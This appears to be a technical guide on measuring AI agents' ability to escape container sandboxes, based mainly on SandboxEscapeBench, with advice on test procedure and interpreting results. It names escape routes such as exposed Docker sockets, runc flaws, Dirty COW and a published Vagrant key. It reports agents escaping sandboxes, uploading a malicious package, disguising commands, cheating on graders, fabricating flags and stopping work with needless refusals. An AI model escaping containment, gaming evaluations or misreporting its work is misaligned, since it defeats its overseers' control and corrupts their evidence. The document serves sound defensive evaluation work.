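In SandboxEscapeBench, Inspect first creates a virtual machine, puts the marker (a flag) in its file system and starts a container inside the machine. When the model requests a command, a custom shell tool passes it through the virtual machine into the container. Inspect runs outside both. Marchand and colleagues built the tasks for virtual machines on a tester's own computer and also ran them on Amazon's cloud.

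The tester should count an escape only if the agent returns exactly the right string, called the flag. A list of suspicious settings or a confident claim to have escaped doesn't count. The flag should be new for each run, because an agent might otherwise remember it from training or find it in another run's notes. Marchand and colleagues print one flag in full in a published transcript, so anyone who reuses the benchmark should check that their flag is different.

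A matching string doesn't show how the agent obtained it, so someone also has to read the transcripts of successful runs.

The outer boundary needs particular care, since an agent escaped from an ordinary virtual machine three times in the Trail of Bits trial. Marchand and colleagues describe their outer layer as having no known vulnerabilities, but it could still have unknown ones. The dedicated hardware recommended for exploit-writing tests therefore makes sense here too.

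### The tasks and the attacker

Each of SandboxEscapeBench's 18 tasks contains a deliberate weakness that was publicly known:

- The four orchestration tasks use an account with too many permissions and three flaws in Kubernetes or related software.
- The eight runtime tasks use privileged mode, an exposed Docker socket, a writable host directory, three excess capabilities, and the runc flaws from 2019 and 2024.
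- The six kernel tasks use a shared process namespace, a missing permission check in control groups, Dirty COW, Dirty Pipe, and flaws in eBPF and network packet sockets.

The agent starts with the shell and network access described earlier, but has no search tool. It is told that it is in a container and has to read the flag, but not which weakness the container has. The prompt describes the work as authorised security research. Nobody monitors the agent or tries to stop it, so it doesn't need to hide what it does. Its only limit is the number of tokens (pieces of text) it can process. Marchand and colleagues exclude attacks on the hypervisor, attacks that read data through the processor's side effects, and attempts to persuade the human operators.

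The results therefore measure what an agent can do when someone asks it to escape from a weakened container. They don't measure how often an agent would try without being asked, or whether it could escape from a container with no known weakness.

A security expert rated each task from 1 to 5, based on how long an experienced professional would need. Two other experts later rated the tasks independently, and no two ratings of the same task differed by more than two levels.

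### The first results

In the first round, nine models had five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Marchand and colleagues collected 803 of the 810 planned attempts. The largest models reliably solved the two easiest levels, which cover mistakes such as an exposed Docker socket. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 succeeded in about 40% of their attempts at level 3. Smaller models did much worse; Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 18% of all its attempts.

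Each tenfold increase in the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. This was an average over many tasks, and a single task may suddenly become solvable once the agent has enough tokens. A failed attempt with 100,000 tokens is therefore weak evidence that one with 2.5 million would fail. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) cites a similar finding from UK AISI on attacks against a simulated company network, where performance showed no sign of levelling off. In the best run, the agent used 100 million tokens and completed 22 of 32 steps.

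Marchand and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 with hints that named the weakness. With budgets of up to 100,000 tokens, the hints helped both models considerably, which suggests that finding the weakness takes much of the early effort. With larger budgets, the hints roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5. The researchers suspect that the hints made GPT-5 narrow its search too soon.

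GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of attempts, compared with about half for its predecessor, GPT-5. In 92% of its failures it stopped working before its budget ran out, and about 46% of its attempts contained language that looked like a refusal, often a request for authorisation. A tester who had used only GPT-5.2 could have taken its low success rate as evidence of a strong sandbox, when the model had often stopped early.

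### Four unintended routes

During development, models found four unplanned ways to reach the flag, including the default logins and the eBPF flaw mentioned earlier. The two login routes did not exploit the container's weakness. In one, the agent connected from the container to the virtual machine over the network and guessed a default user name and password. In the other, it logged in with a private key that the makers of Vagrant, the software managing the virtual machines, publish for initial setup. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the key and where to find it.

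The other two routes used a different kernel flaw from the intended one. In the packet socket task, an agent used an easier flaw in eBPF, so Marchand and colleagues disabled eBPF in that task's kernel. In the eBPF task, Opus 4.5 used Dirty COW even though it had a ready-made program for the intended flaw, so the researchers removed a capability that its route required.

If the researchers had only counted flags, the two login routes would have made the results misleading, because the container itself had not failed. The routes were still a weakness in the environment. A tester who finds such a route should fix it, repeat the affected runs, and check whether production hosts have the same default login.

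### Mythos Preview and the 2026 update

Soon after publishing the benchmark, Marchand and colleagues tested newer models with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The table combines both rounds and gives the share of attempts in which each model retrieved the flag.

| Level (tasks) | Expert's estimated time | Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
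| 1 (3) | Under 10 minutes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 (3) | 10–30 minutes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| 3 (7) | 30 minutes–2 hours | 41% | 41% | 69% | 71% | 66% | 86% |
| 4 (2) | 30–60 minutes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 5 (3) | 1–2 hours | 14% | 0% | 33% | 47% | 47% | 87% |
| All (18) | | 52% | 49% | 66% | 68% | 64% | 84% |

Mythos Preview has solved every task at least once, so AISI's March report that no model solved the hardest scenarios is out of date. People can no longer cite unsolved kernel tasks as evidence of safety. Mythos Preview solved the eBPF task in all five attempts and the packet socket task in three. It did worse at level 4, where both tasks involve Kubernetes. Estimates of how long a human would need are evidently an imperfect guide to how difficult a task is for a model.

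Marchand and colleagues give Opus 4.5's overall success rate as 49% in their main discussion and 52% in their full results. Both figures are consistent with 44 successes. Dividing 44 by the 90 planned attempts gives 49%, but the confidence intervals in the full results imply that only 84 attempts produced a result, and 44 out of 84 is 52%. The higher figure is the better estimate of success per completed attempt.

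Their comparison with Mythos Preview uses a third figure, 56%, which they describe as a share of "samples", but it matches the share of tasks that Opus 4.5 solved at least once (10 of 18). It is therefore comparable with Mythos Preview's 100%, but not with its 84%, which is a share of attempts.

The 44 successes also include two on the eBPF task, although the main discussion reports none at levels 4 and 5. Opus 4.5 may have solved the task through the unintended Dirty COW route, which could explain the discrepancy, but the researchers don't confirm this.

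### When the agent breaks the sandbox

In the longer runs, unlike the first round, agents sometimes crashed their own sandbox while trying an exploit and could then no longer run commands. In an outer crash, usually after a kernel exploit, the whole virtual machine stopped responding. In an inner crash, usually after a runtime exploit, only the container or pod failed. A scan of the failed attempts found 18 outer and 57 inner crashes. The median crash happened 11% of the way through the transcript.

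All 14 of Mythos Preview's failures ended in a crash, as did 20 of Opus 4.6's 31. So Mythos Preview never ran out of budget in a working sandbox without finding the flag. Success rates on the harder tasks stopped rising with larger budgets, but crashes may explain much of this plateau, so it doesn't show that the models had reached their limit.

Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure for the agent because, in a real deployment, it would attract attention and end the agent's access. That makes sense if somebody is watching and the host stays down, but not if an automatic restart gives the agent another try. For someone testing whether the boundary holds, a crash is closer to a near miss than to a pass and belongs in a separate category.

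### Scripts and other agent tests

Testers can learn a good deal without using an agent. *SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) provides 51 hand-written checks that imitate harmful code. Nineteen try to learn about the system and its files, 17 try to read or change files and permissions, eight try to contact the outside world, and seven attempt dangerous operations such as becoming root or filling the disk. When the researchers ran the checks on Dyff, an AI assessment framework, they found environment variables in the container that needed investigation. Some findings are harmless, such as access to the time zone, which most programs may read. The checks are quick to repeat, but they can't combine several small weaknesses as an agent can. Some try to delete system files or shut the machine down, so it is safer to run them on a disposable copy.

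Inspect Evals' *SandboxBench* gives an agent 15 challenges: eight on escape, three on sending data past network filters and four on finding planted credentials. In the escape challenges, the agent must write a marker to the host, and a separate container checks for it. This is stricter than SandboxEscapeBench, where reading a file is enough. An agent that could read every password on the host but change nothing would count as "Contained", so testers should also add a marker for the agent to read.

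SandboxBench is useful because testers can substitute their own container configuration, and one challenge uses a default container with no deliberate weakness as a baseline. But Inspect Evals warns that "Contained" may mean only that the agent did not carry out the attack successfully. In one challenge, the older models tested could not build a kernel module because the image lacked the necessary files, but an agent that brought those files might have succeeded.

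SandboxBench needs two changes before testers use it to approve a sandbox. Its example of a "hardened" container switches off the system-call filter, so testers should not copy it unchanged. The scorer for its network challenges looks for a secret in the agent's output, but the secret might appear there just because the agent printed the file. A record of what arrives outside the sandbox is better evidence. In Red Hat's *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* (2026), a small server outside the sandbox logs every submission it receives, which confirms whether the data got out.

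AgentEscapeBench covers a wider range of sandboxes, including Firecracker and the Chromium browser's sandbox. The agent develops its attack in one virtual machine, and the test framework then runs it in a fresh one, so an attack that depends on changes the agent made to the first machine will fail. According to AgentEscapeBench's *Proof mechanics*, the framework scores the attack each time the agent stops and, if it has failed, returns the result so that the agent can try again. This gives the agent more help than in an ordinary test, which is appropriate when the aim is to find weaknesses.

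### What a run of clean results shows

Suppose an agent attacks a sandbox 60 times and never gets out. If its chance of escaping is p on each run, the chance of 60 clean runs is (1 − p)^60. Setting this to 5% gives the highest escape rate that the result still allows at 95% confidence:

1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

A sandbox that gets through 60 test runs without a failure could still fail about once in every 20 runs. If the true failure rate were higher than that, 60 clean runs would happen less than 5% of the time.

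| Runs without an escape | Escape rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even 0.1% may be too high. Running a 500-question benchmark ten times takes 5,000 runs. If each run independently has a 0.1% chance of an escape, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 99.3%

To keep that chance below 5%, the rate would have to be about one in 97,000. Showing this by testing alone would take roughly 290,000 clean runs, which few testers could manage. A fairly small number of runs can reveal a weak sandbox, but confidence in a strong one also has to come from its design and from how little damage an escape could do.

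These calculations assume that the runs are independent, which they usually aren't. Attempts by the same model against the same configuration tend to have the same result. Opus 4.5 solved eight SandboxEscapeBench tasks in every completed attempt and another eight in none, and only two tasks had mixed results. If a model overlooks a weakness because it doesn't know about it, 60 attempts may reveal little more than the first five.

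Shared information, such as the notes on the message board at OpenAI, can change the result for every run at once. Clean runs from before such a note appeared no longer show what the next agent will do. Testers can estimate this effect by giving some agents everything that agents learned in earlier runs, much as Marchand and colleagues did with their hints.

A new model can have the same effect. Apart from Mythos Preview, the 12 models in the full SandboxEscapeBench results made 56 attempts at the Dirty COW task without success. If those attempts were independent, they would suggest an escape rate below about 5%. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of its five attempts. Opus 4.5 failed this task every time but used Dirty COW as an unintended route through another task. Failure on a task is therefore weak evidence that a model can't use the same flaw elsewhere.

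### A sequence for testers

The tester should first check the settings, both on the host and from inside the sandbox. The host shows which kernel and runtime versions are active, and a script inside the sandbox can check what the agent could read, write or contact. The result should match a written list of what the task needs.

The next step is to place a marker on the host, outside the container. Others can go anywhere else the agent should never reach, such as another run's storage. A fake credential that works nowhere is also useful, because any attempt to use it should raise an alarm. These markers should stay in place during ordinary tests, when nobody has asked the agent to look for them.

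The tester then runs the strongest available agent that is willing to attempt an escape. The trial takes place inside the second boundary, with at least as many tokens as the real test will allow, and some runs should include hints. The tester needs both long attempts and repeated ones, because some SandboxEscapeBench tasks seemed to require a minimum amount of work, while agents solved others after widely varying amounts. The trial should also include a copy of the sandbox with a known weakness, as in the independent test suggested for Edera's product.

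Stop rules have to be in place before the ordinary runs begin. A run should stop automatically if a marker moves, a false credential is used, the sandbox contacts an unapproved address or the host crashes, or if the run exceeds a set limit on time or tokens. Most successful transcripts in the first round of SandboxEscapeBench had fewer than 25 messages, so a person who reviews alerts the next morning will be too late. The tester should trigger each rule on purpose to check that the run ends. The tester should also name someone with the authority to stop the whole test, since staff at OpenAI saw early warnings that did not lead to a stop.

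Logs must be stored where the agent can't change them. The test framework already has the model's requests and the output the model received. The host and network should separately record new processes and containers, kernel errors and connections, and immediately send these records to another machine. After the first freeze in the Trail of Bits trial, the engineer could read what the agent had been doing only because a logged-in session still showed its output, which he considered lucky.

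After each run, the tester destroys the sandbox and builds a new one from the approved image. Trail of Bits also recommends a clean environment for every use. Rashidi describes a system called DeltaBox that speeds up resets by saving only what has changed, so it can restore an earlier state within milliseconds. But restoring the sandbox doesn't clean a shared cache or revoke a stolen key, and a saved state is safe only if it dates from before the agent started. If an escape seems possible, the tester should first save a copy of the disk and memory for investigation, then rebuild the host as well as the sandbox.

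Any change to the model, kernel, image, runtime, network rules or token budget calls for another test. Scripts can check the settings after every update. Running a full set of agent attacks takes longer, but earlier results become unreliable once a more capable model is used or the containment boundary changes.

### What to look for in the logs

The agent's transcript may be wrong about what happened. Comparing it with records from outside the sandbox is usually enough to tell an escape from a crash or a false claim.

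| Event | In the agent's transcript | In the outside records | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape | The correct marker, or files and processes that exist only on the host | Access to the marker, an unexpected process or container, or a new connection | Stop all runs that share the host, save the evidence and replace exposed credentials |
| Crash | Empty output or the same error after every command | A kernel error, a failed container or pod, or a host that stops responding | Stop the run, prevent an automatic retry and find the cause |
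| False success claim | A confident account of an escape with the wrong marker | No access to the marker and no unusual activity | Count a failure, after checking that the logs are complete |

False claims were common in some of the older models. Marchand and colleagues reviewed failed attempts by DeepSeek-R1 and found false claims in 87% of them. The model submitted an average of 21 wrong flags per attempt, and once submitted 94. In one case it described a plausible series of steps and then invented a flag. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 made no false claims.

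A crash can also lead to wrong answers. Once the sandbox stopped responding, some newer models guessed at flags or tried to tell the evaluation team about the problem. A tester who reads only the end of such a transcript might mistake the guesses for dishonesty and miss the crash. Marchand and colleagues looked for crashes by finding the last run of consecutive commands that returned the same error, then comparing the output with known signs of a failed container or virtual machine.

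An escape during an ordinary test can be much harder to notice, because the agent has no reason to submit the marker and a command that reads a host file may look like any other file access in the transcript. Alerts from the host detect these escapes more reliably. An agent with root on the host may be able to turn the alerts off, so a sudden gap in the host's records is a reason to stop the run.

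Testers can use another model to review long transcripts, but they have to check that it has reviewed them all. The model that reviewed SandboxEscapeBench transcripts refused to classify some of them, mostly those involving exploits it considered harmful. Testers most need to see those transcripts, so a person should read every one the model refuses to classify.

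## Judging what a test result says about deployment

Once testers know what happened in each run, someone has to decide what it means for the deployed system. Suppose an agent deletes another team's files during a test. A reader might conclude that the agent can do this, that it tends to do it, or that the deployed product would fail to stop it. These are claims about capability, tendency and safeguards respectively, and each requires the test to match deployment in different ways.

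A claim about capability requires the least resemblance between the test and deployment. The agent must have similar tools, time and access in both, and the target must be as hard to attack as a real one, but testers can switch off filters to find out the most a model can do. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes tests on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with their normal defences in place. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of the 197 challenges and found several zero-days. Irregular left out the deployed model's protections against cyber misuse, and warns against reading the result as an assessment of the protected model. Failures are weaker evidence than successes, as the effect of larger token budgets on SandboxEscapeBench showed.

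A claim about an agent's tendencies depends on whatever affects its choices, so the test has to match the product's instructions, tools and run length. The tasks should be about as hard as in deployment, with a permitted way to finish them. The agent should also have the same reasons as in deployment to believe that its actions have real effects.

A test supports a claim about deployed safeguards only if it includes those safeguards, with the same settings and the same people responding to alerts. Developers sometimes run safeguards on old transcripts instead. Anthropic did this after its models broke into real systems during misconfigured tests. The filters it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the main incidents, and those in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two. But one new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the run, missed the most serious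 incident because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Running safeguards on old transcripts shows whether they recognise a known action, but not what the agent would have tried next if blocked.

A simple formula shows how the claims fit together. Let t be the chance that an agent attempts something harmful in a run, c the chance that the attempt would succeed if no safeguard intervened, and s the chance that a safeguard stops it. The share of deployed runs that end in harm is then:

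t × c × (1 − s)

If t is 2%, c is 50% and s is 90%, harm occurs in one in 1,000 runs. A test that measures only one of these values isn't enough to calculate that figure. The values can also affect each other, since an agent that expects a monitor may avoid trying or hide its actions better.

### Differences that shift the result

The table gives common differences between a test and a deployment. Each effect reverses if the difference runs the other way.

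| Feature | Test compared with deployment | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | More recent patches | Too few escapes |
| Boundary | MicroVM instead of a plain container | Too few escapes |
| Images | Contain answers or extra tools | Capability looks too high |
| Network | Open instead of closed | Too many actions outside the task |
| Credentials | None worth stealing | Possible damage looks too small |
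| Prompts | Short research prompt without the product's rules | Tendency usually looks too high |
| Safeguards | Switched off | Too many harmful actions succeed |
| Monitoring | People review every run | Detection looks too good |
| Run length | Longer than the product allows | Capability and tendency look too high |

Patch levels can matter within hours. In one of Irregular's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol had to run code outside a sandboxed program. The developers had merged a fix for a flaw in that program 55 minutes before the test began, but had not yet released it. The model noticed the fix in the public source code, worked out how to exploit the flaw and succeeded about four hours into the test. The developers released the fix four days later. The same model could have failed if tested on the new release.

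Run length also helps explain why so many agents joined the message board in July. To measure its models' maximum ability, OpenAI had given some of them far more reasoning tokens than its products allow.

A test often differs from deployment in several ways at once. In AISI's July test, Mythos 5 acted out of scope in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. That rate reflects the open internet connection, the disabled classifiers, and the accounts and files that an earlier agent left behind, as well as the model's own tendencies. The prompt may also have contributed. According to OpenAI, it listed the networks the agents could attack but gave no explicit rules for using the internet.

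### Strong tests and weak deployments

Suppose a company tests a coding agent 300 times in a microVM with no network connection, and it never escapes. The company then deploys the agent in ordinary containers that can reach the Docker control socket. The test result provides very little evidence that the agent will stay contained in this deployment, because strong models reliably escape through an exposed socket when asked to.

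If an agent tries to escape in 2% of runs, a 300-run test with no escapes would contain about six failed attempts. If the agent tried as often after deployment and always succeeded, 10,000 runs would produce about 200 escapes. A report that says only that the agent never escaped would omit this warning, so testers should count attempts too. Even that count may underestimate attempts in deployment, because an agent that never sees a control socket during testing has less reason to try one.

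An agent's success rate against a deliberately weakened sandbox does not give the odds of escape from a defended one. Mythos Preview escaped in 84% of its SandboxEscapeBench attempts, but it was told to escape, the sandbox had a planted weakness, and nobody was monitoring it. To estimate the risk to a particular deployment from that figure, an operator would need to know how often the agent tries to escape without being asked, how often the host has a similar weakness, and how often monitoring would stop the attempt.

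Marchand and colleagues chose known flaws so that the benchmark would measure capability under fixed conditions. The 84% does not apply to a host that has none of the planted weaknesses, where the remaining danger comes from other flaws, including zero-days.

If the deployed host has the same flaw and the agent has the same access, an escape in testing shows that one is possible in deployment, because the kernel handles a command the same way in both places. The test does not measure how often escapes will happen.

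### OpenAI's 100-fold reduction

After the July incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how readily a model working on ExploitGym compromises infrastructure outside its task. OpenAI reports that this tendency can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request).

Elsewhere in the same report, OpenAI gives a similar result for its coding product, Codex. It says that with Codex's production harness and prompt, the tendency can fall to less than 1% of its level under the short, generic prompts OpenAI uses to evaluate research models. Codex's prompts encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary.

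The finding is a good reason not to estimate how ChatGPT or Codex would behave from a research agent with a short prompt. But it shows only that the rate "can fall", and the reduction may be smaller for other models or tasks. Its practical meaning also depends on the starting rate, because the reduction is a ratio. If half the runs originally compromised infrastructure, a 100-fold reduction would leave 0.5% that still did. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that would take about 600 runs with no compromises.

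OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so the comparison doesn't show which one made the difference. This matters to companies building their own products on the same models, because they may use neither the new harness nor the new prompt. The model's lower tendency to attack also doesn't mean it has lost the ability, and an injected instruction might still lead it to attack.

OpenAI says its production filters would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym outputs as unsafe, and that a second model, which reviews risky actions in Codex, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run it checked. However, ExploitGym's prompts openly call for an attack. A filter that recognises such a request may do less well when an agent starts with an ordinary coding task and later uses someone else's password without being told to.

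Independent research suggests that instructions matter, but not equally for every model. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) continued 100 real coding sessions with an AI model acting as the user. In one scenario, the agent needed to edit a locked file. When the project's instruction file explicitly prohibited bypassing such protections, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped bypassing them, but Kimi K3 continued.

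Lim and Neo also found that the scenario affected the results more than the choice of model. In the other scenarios, the user only asked questions, or the agent's password failed while a colleague's working password was in a nearby file. The unwanted behaviour appeared in 1% to 94% of runs, depending on the scenario and model. A tester who reports a tendency therefore needs to name the scenario as well as the model.

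### When an agent suspects a test

Even with the right prompt, an agent may behave differently if it recognises a test. Making the test more realistic can reduce this problem. Lim and Neo had a judge model compare pairs of transcripts and choose the more realistic one. It chose their continued sessions over other real sessions 42% of the time, almost the same as for the original sessions (43%). It chose scenarios that an AI model had invented from scratch 29% of the time.

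In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) improved simulated tests by having the model under test criticise each step before it was used. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then rated the simulation as more realistic than a real conversation in 26% of comparisons, up from 10%. Concerning behaviour increased for Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but decreased for GPT-5.5.

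The content of the tests explains much of this difference. The more realistic versions had less obvious wrongdoing and less pressure on the model. GPT-5.5 had often responded to those triggers with drastic actions, such as emailing a regulator, and did so less without them. Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harm hidden in routine work. So the experiment shows realism can change a result in either direction, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a model knowing it is being tested. The models could also still recognise most of the improved simulations. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rated them as more realistic in only 7% and 6% of comparisons.

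Studies disagree on how much a model's behavior changes when it suspects a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes one study in which a model's stated suspicion had little effect on its answers, and another in which it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often. Searching transcripts for such statements may not be enough to detect awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that models can learn about evaluations during training and then act more safely without mentioning a test.

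Models can also misbehave when they suspect a test. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that models misbehaved while still suspecting a test, even after being told that they were deployed. It suggests that the models may have been acting as they thought safety researchers expected. If so, a test could make a model look worse than it would be in use.

Anthropic's investigation is especially relevant because it began with real attacks. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, while repeatedly stating that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later restarted the model from points in the transcript and varied the evidence that the environment was real. Clearer evidence made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed its actions, and it stopped only when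 the evidence was unambiguous.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission to attack. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. Anthropic initially attributed the incidents to the models' belief that they were in a simulation, but now says it relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

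Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world. The comparison between models is probably more informative than the 30% figure, although the newer models may also be better at recognising simulations.

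Testers can get closer to everyday use by replaying ordinary work. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks to test GPT-6 Astra. The model received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI acknowledges that awareness of being tested limits what such results can show. Astra's worse record in UK AISI's supply-chain simulations doesn't contradict this result, since a model may behave better on routine coding tasks and worse during a difficult hacking exercise.

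### How an escape or a bad image corrupts a score

An agent looks more skilled than it is if it finds answers outside its sandbox or in its image, and less skilled than it is if a poisoned image has broken its tools. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, separate "solution contamination", in which the agent finds information that reveals the answer, from "grader gaming", in which it exploits a gap in the scoring. They searched old transcripts at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and found that agents succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of runs on the hacking benchmark Cybench and 4.8% on an internal benchmark. In the internal one, agents crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw.

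Testers can't rely on an agent to report its own cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that, when asked, models described their attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time, and that they often did not mention it in their reasoning. The institute reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, but its automated counts of cheating are still minimum figures.

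The transcript may be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents in the July incident had disguised some of their commands, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. Outside records can help testers check scores as well as suspected escapes.

A faulty environment can also make an agent look better behaved than it is. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) describes a sandbox with four silent faults. One fault made the records that the agent was not supposed to use inaccessible, so it could not use them however broadly it searched. The researchers found this fault only by looking for ways the sandbox might be keeping the agent from misbehaving. They invalidated six pilot runs and discarded another 45. A tampered image could hide misbehaviour in the same way.

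Suppose an agent attempts 100 coding tasks once each and succeeds in 42. The logs show that in eight of those runs it downloaded a newer version of the project from a package server outside the sandbox and copied the fix. The score depends on how the tester treats those eight runs.

| Treatment of the eight runs | Calculation | Score | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as successes | 42 ÷ 100 | 42% | Any route to the answer is acceptable |
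| Count as failures | 34 ÷ 100 | 34% | The agent could not have solved these tasks itself |
| Leave out | 34 ÷ 92 | 37% | These tasks were about as hard as the others |

Agents often search for shortcuts when a task is hard, so leaving these runs out tends to make the remaining set easier. If the logs caught every copied answer, the agent's score on the full set without copying would have been between 34%, if it had solved none of the eight tasks by itself, and 42%, if it had solved all of them. The tester can narrow that range by closing the route and repeating the eight runs. If the agent then solves two of the tasks, the score is 36%.

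The 34% score is also uncertain because there were only 100 runs. Its 95% confidence interval is about 25% to 44%, wider than the gap between the scoring methods. The tester should choose the main method before seeing the results, report the other two scores, and list the eight outside downloads as a separate security finding.

### METR's range for GPT-5.6 Sol

How cheating is treated matters far more for some measures. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model cheated in several ways, including hiding exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests and extracting source code that described the expected answer.

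METR's standard method counts such attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, at least 24 times as long. In the coding example, the highest score was only about 1.2 times the lowest.

Excluding the cheating attempts gives an estimate of 71 hours, but the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. The exclusion left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for estimating a long horizon. Removing suspicious runs can therefore remove much of the evidence a test was supposed to provide.

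METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. METR also thinks the test's prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. Anyone who quotes the 11.3 hours should therefore state how METR treated cheating and include the other estimates.

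### A limitations statement

A test report should describe its environment in enough detail for readers to compare it with their own deployment. The following statement continues the coding example, with invented version numbers and shortened digests.

> This test measures capability. The agent solved 34 of 100 coding tasks inside its sandbox and copied the answer from the package server in eight other runs, so its score without that route would have been between 34% and 42%. The results apply only to the tested model version and configuration, and they do not estimate how often the agent would misbehave in the product or how well the product's safeguards would work. Each run had its own Firecracker microVM on a host with no unrelated work, while the product uses ordinary containers on shared hosts, where the agent may find it easier to escape. The host and guest both ran Linux 6.12.41 with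 all distribution patches available on 1 September 2026, but the testers did not check the kernels on the product's hosts. The agent's image was sha256:7c1e…a902 and the scoring image was sha256:b940…3fd1; the run records contain the full digests. The agent had no credentials and could reach only the package server, which offered newer versions of some projects. The product has a different system prompt, internet access, users' credentials, safety filters and live monitoring, and its sessions can last longer than the two hours allowed here. The agent had no instructions to escape, and the logs show no escape to the host, but this does not establish that the microVM would withstand a deliberate attack.
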